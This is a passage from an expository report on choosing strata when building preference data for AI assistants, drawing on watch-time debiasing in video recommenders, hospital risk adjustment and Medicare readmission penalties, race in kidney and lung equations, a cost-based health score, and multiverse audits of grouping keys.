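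In a 24-hour live test, each method served 5% of Kuaishou's users, or more than 15 million people. The version with 30 strata raised total watch time by 0.746% compared with predicting seconds. A typical improvement at the company is about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change significantly, so the test is strong evidence that people watched more but not that they liked what they watched any better. Kuaishou then adopted the method.

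### Nine seconds or a minute

Suppose a viewer watches most of a short clip and the beginning of a long video.

| | 10-second clip | Five-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Time watched | 9 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Share of the video watched | 90% | 20% |
| Position within its stratum | 80th percentile | 40th percentile |

A pipeline that builds preference pairs from seconds watched would mark the five-minute video as preferred, and one that uses quantiles would mark the clip. The log doesn't show which is right, because the viewer may have loved the clip or just let it run, and may have enjoyed the minute of the longer video or spent it waiting for the video to get to the point.

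D2Q can rank a long video above a 10-second clip that has a higher predicted percentile. If it predicts the 80th percentile for the clip and the 40th for the long video, its last step converts these to watch times of 9 and 60 seconds. Unless the viewer replays the clip, its watch time can't exceed 10 seconds, so it ranks below any video with a predicted watch time of 11 seconds. Short videos count equally in training, but the final ranking still favours longer ones.

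Zhan and colleagues keep the effect of clip length on watch time and call it natural, but keeping it is a value judgment, because it counts an extra minute of attention as a gain whatever the viewer got from it. Ranking by quantile would have been just as easy. It would have helped viewers who prefer short clips, and probably lowered the total watch time that the company wanted to raise.

The causal argument doesn't force the choice either. For viewer $U$, video $V$, length $D$ and watch time $W$, the back-door adjustment that they start from is

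$$\sum_d P(D=d)\;\mathbb{E}[W \mid U, V, D=d],$$

an average over all lengths in proportion to how common they are. D2Q replaces this average with the prediction for the video's own stratum. That is practical, since a 10-second clip has no five-minute version, but it means that a video's length still counts in its score.

### Later corrections for length

When someone finishes a 10-second clip, their watch time ranks near the top of the clip's stratum, even if their interest was mild. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, criticize D2Q and similar methods for treating every full play as a sign of equally strong interest. In two public data sets, people who finished a long video were more likely to like or forward it than people who finished a short one.

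Zhao and colleagues instead estimate how long someone would have watched if the video had been long enough. If two people finish a 30-second video, the log records 30 seconds for both, even if one would have stopped at 32 seconds and the other would have stayed for two minutes. In training, a full play therefore counts only as evidence that the person wanted to watch for at least 30 seconds. Any estimate beyond that can't be checked against the log, because the video ended there. To convert the estimated time into interest, Zhao and colleagues assume that each further second of a video is less rewarding than the last but takes the same effort to watch.

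The criticism matters most where full plays are common. In data from WeChat, full plays made up 45.5% of views. D2Q did worse there than predicting watch time in seconds with two of three model designs. With one of those two, D2Q put 68.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 69.6% for predicting seconds and 71.3% for the new method. With the third design, D2Q slightly outperformed both. In a week-long live test on another platform, the new method raised watch time by 2.9%.

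Researchers also disagree about where video length belongs in the causal diagram. Zhao and colleagues compare their method with one that treats length as a confounder and another that treats it as a mediator, a step through which the video itself affects watch time. If length is a mediator, removing its influence also removes part of the video's own effect on watch time.

Researchers at ByteDance, which developed TikTok, made the strata much finer. In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) rank each watch time against those of all viewers of the same video and against the same viewer's watch times for other videos of similar length, then combine the two ranks.

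Ranking within strata provably gives every stratum an average label of one half. When each video is a stratum, this removes every stable difference between videos, including quality as well as length, creator and popularity. If nearly everyone finishes one video and abandons another after two seconds, both have an average label of one half. Ranking each viewer's videos against one another can still tell them apart. In live tests, ranking within viewers raised watch time by 0.25%, ranking within videos by 0.06%, and combining the two by 0.32%.

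In the overdue-bill cases in Log 2, the assistant resolved 90% of routine cases and 40% of hardship cases. Quantiles computed within each need would hide this difference because they would average one half for both needs. Liu and colleagues suggest using their quantiles as rewards in GRPO, where advantages already average zero in every rollout group.

Kuaishou's newer work makes a more modest claim. In *DADF*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) keep the existing predictor unchanged and multiply its output by a learned correction, so a prediction of 20 seconds might become 24. The predictor overestimated short views and underestimated long ones among videos of every length, so they don't treat video length as the cause. They stratify by length only because the corrections behave differently in each stratum. In three live tests, the method raised time spent per device by between 0.2% and 0.65%,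 and it now runs on all of the traffic. It predicts watch time better, but the paper doesn't address whether long videos get too much exposure.

YouTube moved away from watch time as the target. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) treats watch time, likes, dislikes and survey answers as imperfect measurements of how much a viewer valued a video. One part of the model predicts these signals from the video's length, the viewer's habits and the session. Another part explains what the first part leaves unexplained, and the ranking uses that remainder.

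The new model was worse than the old one at predicting which videos people would finish, scoring 0.672 overall against 0.690. The score rose by 0.003 on average for videos over a minute and fell by only 0.005 for shorter ones. Most of the overall drop therefore probably came from comparisons between videos of different lengths, where the old model could rely on short videos being easy to finish. In a 14-day live test on YouTube Shorts, the company's main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67%. The paper doesn't define that measure, so outsiders can't judge how close it comes to what viewers value.

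Designers may also decide to correct for features other than length. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a YouTube system that adjusts predicted satisfaction separately for each level of familiarity with a creator or genre. The adjustment shifted watch time towards new material without lowering the total. Designers still have to judge whether familiarity distorts a preference or is part of it, because total watch time can't show which is true.

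### Five songs that reverse a ranking

Researchers can also use strata to correct tests that compare recommenders. They usually test a new recommender on ratings that people gave while an older system chose much of what those people saw. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) shows that a few items with very high exposure can determine the result.

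The table compares two standard recommenders, BPR and MF, on Yahoo music ratings. The score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when songs a person likes appear near the top of the list.

| Ratings used | Songs | BPR | MF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, pooled | 1,000 | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| Songs with lower exposure (92% of ratings) | 995 | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Songs with the highest exposure (8% of ratings) | 5 | 0.622 | 0.330 |
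| Both strata, weighted by share of ratings | 1,000 | 0.249 | 0.256 |
| Separate test with randomly chosen songs | 1,000 | 0.169 | 0.172 |

Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR) beat matrix factorization (MF) in the pooled test because of five songs out of 1,000, but MF did better when people rated songs chosen at random. In a set of film ratings, a comparison was reversed in the same way because of 4 of the 3,449 items.

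BPR wins in one of the strata, so this isn't strictly Simpson's paradox. The result depends on how much weight the five songs get. The pooled test evaluates each person's whole list at once, which here gave those songs more weight than their 8% share of the ratings.

Jadidinejad and colleagues form the strata by propensity, the estimated chance that the old system showed an item. They score each recommender within each stratum and average the scores, weighting each stratum by its share of the ratings. The data sets don't record what the old system showed, so they estimate propensity from the number of ratings each item received. This is risky because people may also rate an item more often when they like it, so the count is partly a post-response variable.

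Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 versions of various recommenders with the pooled test and again with the stratified one. To check the results, they compared each ranking with one based on ratings of randomly chosen items. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

| Data | Pooled τ | Stratified τ | Improvement in τ | Pairs of recommenders in the right order |
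|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo music | 0.622 | 0.710 | 14% | 81.1% → 85.5% |
| Coat shopping | 0.202 | 0.283 | 40% | 60.1% → 64.2% |

The last column converts τ into a share of pairs, ignoring ties. By that measure, both improvements are about 4 percentage points, and the 40% looks large mainly because agreement on the coat data was initially so poor. The gain on Yahoo also disappeared when the score counted only the top 10 or 20 songs, which people are most likely to see.

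Ignoring the items with the highest exposure worked even better on the coat data, with a τ of 0.509. Weighting the strata by their share of the ratings was therefore not the best choice there, and discovering this required randomized ratings.

### People who fit no group

Many recommenders rely on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will agree again. *Identifying Grey Sheep Users in Collaborative Filtering* calls people whose tastes are too unusual for this assumption to hold "grey sheep". A finer split can give a small group with a shared need its own stratum, but it can't help someone whose tastes match nobody else's, because the recommender would have nobody else in that stratum to learn from.

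Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett use clustering to find grey sheep, users with unusual tastes, by leaving out anyone who isn't similar enough to any cluster. They report that grey sheep can affect a recommender's accuracy, depending on how sparse the data are. Someone has to set the similarity threshold. A strict threshold excludes people whose tastes are only slightly uncommon, while a loose one puts almost everyone in a cluster, even people it doesn't suit. A method like P-GRPO, which grouped film viewers by age, gender and occupation, can miss grey sheep altogether, since unusual tastes may not be related to any of those traits.

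Recommenders also serve much larger groups badly. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) found that about 83% of users had reading histories in which at least a fifth of the books were unpopular. Most of the algorithms it tested gave less accurate recommendations to readers with niche or diverse tastes. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) found that two algorithms recommended only popular films, even to viewers with the most niche tastes. One does this by design, but the other is supposed to personalize its recommendations.

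A broad label such as "niche" can hide differences in how well a recommender serves the people within the group. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that two common algorithms were less accurate for music listeners outside the mainstream than for mainstream listeners. But within the non-mainstream group, a cluster named for ambient music got better recommendations on average than mainstream listeners, and a cluster named for hard music got the worst of all. A correction for the whole non-mainstream group would give extra help to some people who don't need it and might do too little for those who do.

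### What carries over to preference construction

D2Q trains on ranks within strata, then uses each stratum's distribution of watch times to convert those ranks back to a common scale before choosing between videos. This last step may be the most useful part to copy. A preference pipeline that keeps only the label can't do this. If it also stored the outcomes from Log 2, a designer could see that the winning reply resolves 92% of routine cases but only 60% of hardship cases.

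The strata carry over less directly to assistants. D2Q groups videos by length, which is a property of the response, whereas a need belongs to the person asking. The closest counterpart to D2Q's grouping in an assistant is comparing answers within bands of similar length. This is a bigger drawback for an assistant than for a recommender, because a recommender can't change how long a video is, but an assistant also has to learn how long its answers should be.

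Companies with large recommenders can test such choices on real behaviour. Kuaishou, for example, measured total watch time to within about 0.15% in a day. An assistant's developer can randomize replies too, as in Log 2, but even a huge test can miss harm to a small group. For a group with 1% of Kuaishou's users, the margin of error would be about ten times as wide, or 1.5%, if their watch times varied as much as everyone else's. That is twice the gain the test found, so the new method could have made that group's recommendations worse without anyone noticing.

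Randomization also doesn't determine which outcome to measure. A video company can decide to maximize watch time because it earns money from attention, even if viewers would prefer another goal, but people disagree about what counts as success for an assistant. After a reply about an overdue electricity bill, a developer could count whether the person wrote again, said they were satisfied, paid the bill, or still had electricity a month later. If the log records only whether the person wrote again, someone who gave up looks the same as someone whose problem was solved. Even in a perfectly randomized test, Reply A could do better on one of these measures and Reply B on another.

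## What hospitals and clinics learned from risk adjustment

A hospital's death rate depends on how ill its patients were when they arrived as well as on its care, much as an assistant's success rate depends on what people need. Risk adjustment corrects a provider's results for how ill or disadvantaged its patients were beforehand. Governments and insurers use it to compare hospitals and decide how much to pay them, so their choice of which patient differences to count affects hospitals' income.

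### Observed and expected deaths

The usual method is indirect standardization, which compares a hospital's deaths with the number an average hospital would have had with the same patients. An analyst sorts patients into risk classes and computes

$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\sum_k n_k r_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of this hospital's patients in class $k$ and $r_k$ is the death rate in that class across all hospitals. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than expected.

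Suppose that 2% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die nationally. Two hospitals, Hill and Lake, each have death rates of 1% for low-risk patients and 12% for high-risk patients, but Hill treats mostly low-risk patients and Lake mostly high-risk ones.

| | Hill | Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 900, of whom 9 died | 100, of whom 1 died |
| High-risk patients | 100, of whom 12 died | 900, of whom 108 died |
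| Observed deaths | 21 | 109 |
| Expected deaths | 18 + 10 = 28 | 2 + 90 = 92 |
| Observed over expected | 0.75 | 1.18 |

Hill seems to have 25% fewer deaths than expected and Lake 18% more. Both are better than average with low-risk patients and worse with high-risk ones, and each ratio mostly reflects the kind of patient the hospital sees most. If Lake cut its high-risk death rate to 11%, it would match Hill in one risk class and beat it in the other, but its ratio would still be 1.09.

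Direct standardization applies each hospital's rates to the same set of patients. With all 2,000 patients from the example, both hospitals would have 130 deaths, or 6.5%.

Shahian and Normand (2008), in *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, examined this problem with data on 4,393 adults who had bypass surgery at 14 Massachusetts hospitals. A risk-adjusted result compares a hospital with an average provider treating the same mix of patients. Shahian and Normand conclude that such a result shouldn't be used to compare two hospitals directly unless their patient mixes overlap reasonably well.

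Direct standardization has weaknesses too. Lake's death rate among low-risk patients is based on one death among 100 patients, so a second death would have doubled it. The direct method may also judge a hospital on patients it is unlikely to treat, as *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance* points out.

Direct standardisation becomes impractical when the adjustment uses thousands of combinations of age, diagnosis and other features, because most hospitals have no patients in most of them. In *Direct risk standardisation*, Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013) suggest predicting each patient's risk, grouping patients by predicted risk, and then applying each hospital's rates in those groups to a common population. They illustrate this with 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals and a model with more than 5,000 combinations. The method reduces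 these combinations to a few risk groups, but patients in the same group are alike only in their risk of the outcome the model predicts.

The choice of method also matters for preference data. In Log 1, the two replies together resolved 90.5% of routine cases and 38% of hardship cases. At those rates, Reply A would be expected to resolve 659.2 of its cases, and it resolved 652, a ratio of 0.99. Reply B would be expected to resolve 140.8, and it resolved 148, a ratio of 1.05. Multiplying these ratios by the overall success rate of 80% gives 79% for A and 84% for B, whereas the direct comparison gave 76% and 84%.

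Indirect standardization therefore picks the right reply here but shrinks B's lead from 8 points to 5. A's failure with people in hardship barely affects its ratio, because they made up only 20 of its 740 cases. A also handled nine-tenths of the routine cases, so the standard for those cases comes mostly from A's own results. A pipeline that prefers whichever action beat its prediction by more is making this kind of indirect comparison. The JD.com advertising system does this, but it limits the distortion by matching similar periods.

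### Should poverty count as a risk?

Few people object to adjusting for age or heart failure. Deciding whether to adjust for poverty is harder, because poverty can affect both a patient's health and the care the patient gets.

Suppose that after the same illness, 20% of poor patients and 14% of other patients return to hospital within 30 days. Nationally, one patient in five is poor, so the average return rate is 15.2%. A hospital where three patients in five are poor matches the national rate for each group, but 17.6% of its patients return. Without an adjustment for poverty, its ratio of actual to expected returns is 1.16, and a program that penalizes high ratios takes money from it. With the adjustment, its expected rate rises to 17.6% and its ratio is 1.

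The case for adjusting is that hospitals can't control their patients' income or whether they have someone at home to look after them. McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty*, add that penalties take resources from the hospitals whose patients have the most complex needs, and may discourage hospitals from treating such patients.

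The argument against the adjustment is that the 20% includes the effects of any worse care that hospitals give poor patients. If staff rush these patients' discharge instructions or fail to arrange follow-up appointments, bad care causes some of the 6-point gap, and the adjustment makes that part of the expected standard. A hospital could then have six more returns per hundred among poor patients than among others and still score 1.

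Both accounts fit the same readmission figures. If poverty causes 4 of the 6 points and worse care causes 2, adjusting for the whole gap excuses the worse care, while not adjusting penalizes hospitals for the effects of poverty. Estimating the split requires other evidence, such as whether better follow-up lowers poor patients' readmission rate.

### Peer groups in the US readmissions program

The United States settled this dispute by law for one large program. In October 2012, Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65, began cutting payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a page by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says the cut can reach 3% of a hospital's base payments for all its ordinary Medicare stays, not only those for the illnesses measured.

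The program covers heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease, bypass surgery, and planned hip and knee replacement. For each one, CMS computes an excess readmission ratio, which is a hospital's predicted rate of unplanned readmissions within 30 days divided by its expected rate. The expected rate is what an average hospital would have with the same patients. The predicted rate also reflects the hospital's own record. The model pulls small hospitals' predicted rates towards the average because a few bad months could be chance, but this can also hide bad care.

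At first, every hospital with a ratio above 1 on any of these measures faced a cut. Since the 2019 fiscal year, the 21st Century Cures Act has required Medicare to compare each hospital with others that have a similar share of dual-eligible patients. These patients qualify for both Medicare and full benefits from Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. CMS sorts hospitals into five peer groups by this share and replaces the threshold of 1 with each group's median ratio.

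McCarthy and colleagues applied the old and new rules to the same results from 3,173 hospitals for four of the conditions. In the group of hospitals with the most dual-eligible patients, those patients made up more than 30.98% of stays. The table also shows the typical cut that hospitals actually faced in the last year of the old rule and the first year of the new one.

| | 634 hospitals with the most dual-eligible patients | Other 2,539 hospitals |
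|---|---|---|
| Penalized under the old rule | 91.6% | 75.9% |
| Penalized under the new rule | 77.6% | 74.4% |
| Median payment cut, 2018 (old rule) | 0.46% | 0.32% |
| Median payment cut, 2019 (new rule) | 0.28% | 0.35% |

Across all groups, 217 hospitals avoided a penalty under the new rule that they would have received under the old one, and 89 received a penalty they would have avoided. Those that newly avoided a penalty were mostly small, with a median of 65 beds, compared with 176 for hospitals penalized under both rules.

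The law requires estimated total payments to stay the same under the new rule, so lower penalties for some hospitals require higher penalties for others. Healio's *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program led to shift in excess readmission penalties* (2019) reports results from a study led by the physician Karen Joynt Maddox. Penalties fell by $22.4 million in the fifth of hospitals with the most dual-eligible patients and rose by $12.3 million in the fifth with the fewest. The largest changes for single hospitals were a decrease of more than $436,000 and an increase of $225,000. Joynt Maddox considers the new program significantly fairer.

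Penalties have stayed nearly equal since. Advisory Board (2025) reports an average penalty for fiscal 2026 of 0.33% for hospitals with the highest share of dual-eligible patients and 0.35% for those with the lowest. But this is weak evidence of equally good care, because the method produces most of the equality. About half the hospitals in any group must be above that group's median on each measure. If every hospital in one group doubled its readmissions, the group's median would double too, and the same hospitals would be above it. Ranking watch times within each video has the same effect.

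### Adjusting patients or grouping hospitals

CMS could instead have added dual eligibility to the patient features that determine the expected rate, which would probably have changed much less. *Association of Medicaid Eligibility With Surgical Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries* tested this adjustment using Medicare claims for surgery in Michigan. Of 61 hospitals, 27 kept the same rank and only 6 moved by more than one place, while the average readmission rate changed by 0.1 percentage points. Surgical patients may differ from people admitted with heart failure, but there is also a general reason to expect a smaller effect.

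Suppose a poor patient is 6 percentage points more likely to be readmitted than a better-off patient at the same hospital. One set of hospitals has 10% poor patients and another has 45%. The difference in patients then explains $0.35 \times 6 = 2.1$ points of the gap in readmission rates between the two sets. If the actual gap is 4 points, the other 1.9 must come from something else, such as poorer neighbourhoods, fewer nurses or worse care. An adjustment based on differences between patients within hospitals leaves those 1.9 points in the comparison. Judging each hospital against the median of its own set removes all 4 points, because hospitals in one set are no longer compared with hospitals in the other.

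Pipeline designers face the same choice when they can record either a person's need or the organization the person wrote to. Grouping by organization removes unrecorded differences in need, but it also removes differences in how well the organizations serve people.

Peer grouping also applies one standard to all of a hospital's patients, whatever their own income. A wealthy patient at a hospital with many dual-eligible patients comes under the same standard as the poor patients there, and a different standard from a poor patient at a wealthy hospital. Dual eligibility also partly reflects government policy, since states set different income limits for Medicaid. The same person can count as poor in one state and not in another, and Healio reports that hospitals in the states with the highest limits were more likely to see their penalties fall.

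Leaving out social disadvantage also has drawbacks. A separate Medicare program, which doesn't adjust for it, cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst records on infections and other harm during a stay. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* found that safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, had a 41% higher risk of a penalty. The penalties may still have been justified, because a hospital is more plausibly responsible for an infection caught during a stay than for a readmission three weeks later.

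### The rules in force in 2026

Peer groups still apply in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from HFMA, an association of health-care finance staff, gives the government's estimate that 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals (83%) will be penalized, losing an average of 0.48% of their payments. That estimate uses patients discharged in 2022 and 2023. MHA's *CMS Releases FY 2026 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule* reports that the actual penalties will use data from July 2023 to June 2025 and now count patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare.

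CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) adds readmissions after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, starting in fiscal 2030. Hospitals will get two years of confidential reports first. The new measure adjusts for age, other diseases, frailty and signs of severe sepsis, but HFMA notes that it leaves out complications that arise during the first stay. Adjusting for those would excuse harm the hospital may have caused. The payment formula therefore follows the same rule as the one against grouping on post-response variables.

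Another Medicare program briefly accounted for poverty in a different way. Its Health Equity Adjustment kept a common standard for all hospitals but gave bonus points to those that performed well while treating many dual-eligible patients. The American Hospital Association reports that CMS removed the adjustment in its fiscal 2026 rule.

Hospitals have little power to contest how Medicare groups them. They get 30 days to check the calculation, but they can't correct the underlying claims during that period. The regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, also bars administrative and judicial review of the proportion of dual-eligible patients.

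### Race in kidney equations

Some medical formulas include race in the definition of a normal result. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys filter from the blood. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had found that Black people in their studies had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. Supporters attributed this to greater muscle mass, with little direct evidence.

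The race factor could delay a Black patient's kidney transplant. In the United States, patients who aren't yet on dialysis start to earn waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute. The factor raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9, so a Black patient with that result couldn't start earning time until the disease got worse.

In 2021, two US kidney organizations recommended a new equation that estimates kidney function without using race. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared the estimates with direct measurements. These are the median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

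| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the factor simply dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation still has some error, but the error is about the same size for both groups and reverses direction for Black patients. More Black people now count as having kidney disease, and some people who aren't Black no longer do.

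From January 2023, US rules required transplant centres to identify Black candidates whom the old factor had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 people had received credit for an average of two years, and that more than 2,800 of them had since had a transplant.

Correcting an injustice in the waiting list for scarce organs still moves other people back. Patients who aren't Black can also lose directly, because an estimate of kidney function that is too high may delay their diagnosis or their placement on the list. A lower estimate doesn't help every Black patient, because it can rule out the diabetes drug metformin, reduce the dose of other medicines, or prevent someone from donating a kidney to a relative.

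A better measurement can reduce this conflict. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues found that equations using both substances were more accurate and had smaller differences between the racial groups, even without race as an input. If race was included as a proxy for muscle mass, using a measurement less affected by muscle reduces the need for it.

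### Race in lung equations

Lung tests compare the amount of air a person can blow out to the normal value for someone of the same age, sex and height. American equipment commonly lowered that normal value by 10% to 15% for Black patients, because healthy Black people in reference studies had smaller lung volumes on average. If a patient blows out 3.0 litres and the unadjusted normal value is 4.0 litres, the result is 75% of normal. A 15% reduction lowers the normal value to 3.4 litres and raises the result to 88%, which may no longer count as impaired.

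Part of the difference in lung volume may come from body proportions, since people of the same height can have trunks of different lengths. Polluted air, poor nutrition and childhood illness also reduce lung volume. To the extent that these causes explain the difference, the adjustment treats damage as normal, much as an adjustment for poverty can treat worse hospital care as normal.

In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended interpreting lung function tests with equations that don't include race. The next year, James Diao and colleagues estimated that this change would move about 12.5 million people in the United States into or out of a category of breathing impairment. Classifications of one type of impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5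 billion for white veterans.

Equations with and without race predicted later respiratory problems about equally well in that study, so predictive accuracy was not a reason to prefer either. Removing race also leaves some Black patients worse off. A lower result can bring a disability payment, but it can also disqualify someone from firefighting or make a surgeon reluctant to remove part of a cancerous lung. Because the same formula is used for many decisions, whether an adjustment helps a person depends on which decision follows.

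### A score that predicted cost in place of illness

A formula that leaves out race can still treat racial groups differently. US health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such score, which did not use race, at a large academic hospital. They used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital's program automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

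Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score, in effect treating each score as a stratum. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure.

The cause was the label the developers had trained the score to predict, medical spending. They reasonably assumed that sicker people cost more, but Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, jobs that make appointments difficult, distrust, and discrimination by doctors.

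The score was roughly calibrated for cost, its own target, in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. A check against cost would therefore have found little wrong, and the problem became visible only when the researchers brought in a separate measure of health.

They estimated the effect of a correction in two ways, which give very different numbers.

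| How patients reach the top 3% | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Original commercial score | 17.7% |
| Simulated swap until the patients at the margin are equally ill | 46.5% |
| New score trained on this hospital's costs | 14.1% |
| New score trained on chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The swap replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. It used each patient's race and actual number of conditions, so it measures the size of the disparity better than it predicts what a new score would achieve. The last two rows are closer to what a developer could do, because both scores predicted from the previous year's records without using race. Changing the label almost doubled the share of Black patients.

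The change also made the score worse at identifying high-cost patients. Patients in the top 3% of the new cost score accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the score trained on chronic conditions. That difference might justify using the cost score in a program meant to save money, but not in one meant to help the sickest people.

Doctors made the final decision about most patients, but their review corrected much less of this than a better label would have. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

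A preference pipeline could make the same mistake if it used the staff time spent on each bill problem as a measure of need. People who gave up after the first message would then look like easy cases, just like people who had only forgotten to pay.

### What an adjustment excuses

When an adjustment sets a separate standard for people with some feature, the usual difference between them and others no longer counts as a failure. Conditional parity accepts some differences in this way, and risk adjustment puts a number on each one. Every adjustment therefore needs a stated reason that fits the decision.

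Suppose the developer of the assistant in Log 2 judges the next version by dividing its successes by the number expected from the log's overall success rates, which are 90% for routine cases and 40% for hardship cases. A version that repeats those rates scores 1 for each need. But the 40% is an average over two replies, and Reply B alone resolved 60% of hardship cases. Measured against that rate, the new version scores 0.67 for hardship, so people in hardship are getting less help than the developer already knows how to give. Basing expected successes on the average builds past failures into the standard. Using the best known reply reduces this problem, although even that reply may be poor.

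Grouping by need makes the comparison between replies fair. But if a developer wants to know whether people in hardship get enough help, adjusting for need would hide the gap they are looking for.

Predicting the outcome is not a sufficient reason to add a feature to the key either. Race predicted creatinine, and dual eligibility predicts readmission, but neither fact determines what a patient should be able to expect. Suppose a designer adds "premium customer" to the key because premium customers' problems get solved more often. If those customers have easier problems, a record of the problem itself would be a better feature, as cystatin C was a better feature than race for estimating kidney function. If the company gives them faster access to staff, the company created the difference and can't use it to excuse worse service for everyone else.

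## Auditing a stratification and writing down its judgments

A finished set of preference pairs doesn't show whether its designers put "premium customer" in the grouping key, because the pairs contain only responses and labels. To check the key, a reviewer needs the log, the program that built the pairs, and some cases that the pipeline never trained on. The audit then has four steps:

1. Rebuild the preferences under several defensible keys and count the labels that change direction.
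2. List the known needs and count the people behind each label.
3. Search for groups that nobody labelled.
4. Test the trained model on new cases, using labels from people who have the need and randomized outcomes where they exist.

### Rebuilding the labels under other keys

The first step borrows a method from psychology. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), Sara Steegen and colleagues point out that researchers make many arbitrary choices when they turn raw observations into a data set, and usually report the result of only one combination. A multiverse analysis runs the same test on every reasonable combination. Steegen and colleagues applied this to a published study of 275 women that had linked religiosity to fertility and relationship status. The choices included which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile and whether a woman dating one person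 counted as single. Only 7 of the 120 combinations, including the published one, gave a statistically significant result.

With preference data, the reviewer changes the key, rebuilds the labels, and checks which reply the new labels favour in each situation. Comparing single pairs doesn't work, because a pair made from one success and one failure never changes direction. It disappears only if the new key puts its two cases in different strata.

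Suppose the original pipeline for Log 2 has no key and follows the majority, so it favours Reply A for all 1,000 people. Adding the need as a key changes the label for 100 of them, which is everyone in hardship. The reviewer should count changes separately for each need, because reporting only that "10% of labels changed" would make the key seem unimportant.

A high count shows that the labels depend on the key, but not which key is right. A count of zero proves little if every key leaves out the same confounder. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests sensitivity analysis for preference data whose usual assumptions may fail, and a simple version works here. A hidden feature biases a comparison by roughly its effect on the success rate times the difference in how common it is among the people who got each reply. In the hardship stratum of Log 1, B leads by 20 points.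 To cancel that lead, a feature that raises success by 50 points would have to be 40 points more common among people who got B. B's 5-point lead in the routine stratum is much easier to cancel, since a feature that raises success by 25 points would have to be only 20 points more common among people who got B.

Not every key belongs in the count. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, distinguish defensible choices from equivalent ones. A choice is defensible if a researcher could justify it on its own. Two choices are equivalent if they are interchangeable by a stated criterion, such as measuring the same effect. The guide uses an earlier scheme with three types: E for equivalent, N for nonequivalent and U for uncertain. If the criterion is a fair comparison of the replies' total effects in Log 1, the keys might sort like this:

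| Key | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Need | E | compares people with the same need |
| Need and bill type | E | does the same, with smaller strata |
| Need, bill type and region | U | leaves one person with Reply A in each hardship stratum |
| Nothing | N | leaves out a known confounder |
| Need and whether the person wrote again | N | the reply can change whether people write again |

If the pipeline's own key is type N, the reviewer has found an error, even if few labels change. Short and colleagues advise researchers to register their list of choices in advance and to document which combinations they reject and why.

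### Counting the people behind each label

The list of needs has to come from outside the pairs, because a need that produced no pairs won't appear in them. Debt advisers and people who have been behind on a bill could help write it. For each need, the reviewer then reports how many people got each reply, how many pairs resulted, and how many labels are based on only one observation.

The number of pairs can be misleading, because a few people can account for many pairs. The hardship stratum in Log 1 yields 1,584 pairs of a resolved and an unresolved case, but only 20 people in it got Reply A, so each of them appears in 79 pairs on average. A label based on one person is weaker still, because a single resolved case is consistent with any true success rate from about 3% to 100%. Labels based on this little evidence are common. In MCGPO, the evidence for the less-supported action was a single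 attempt in 78% of pairs, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a human preference data set in which most comparisons had only one labeller.

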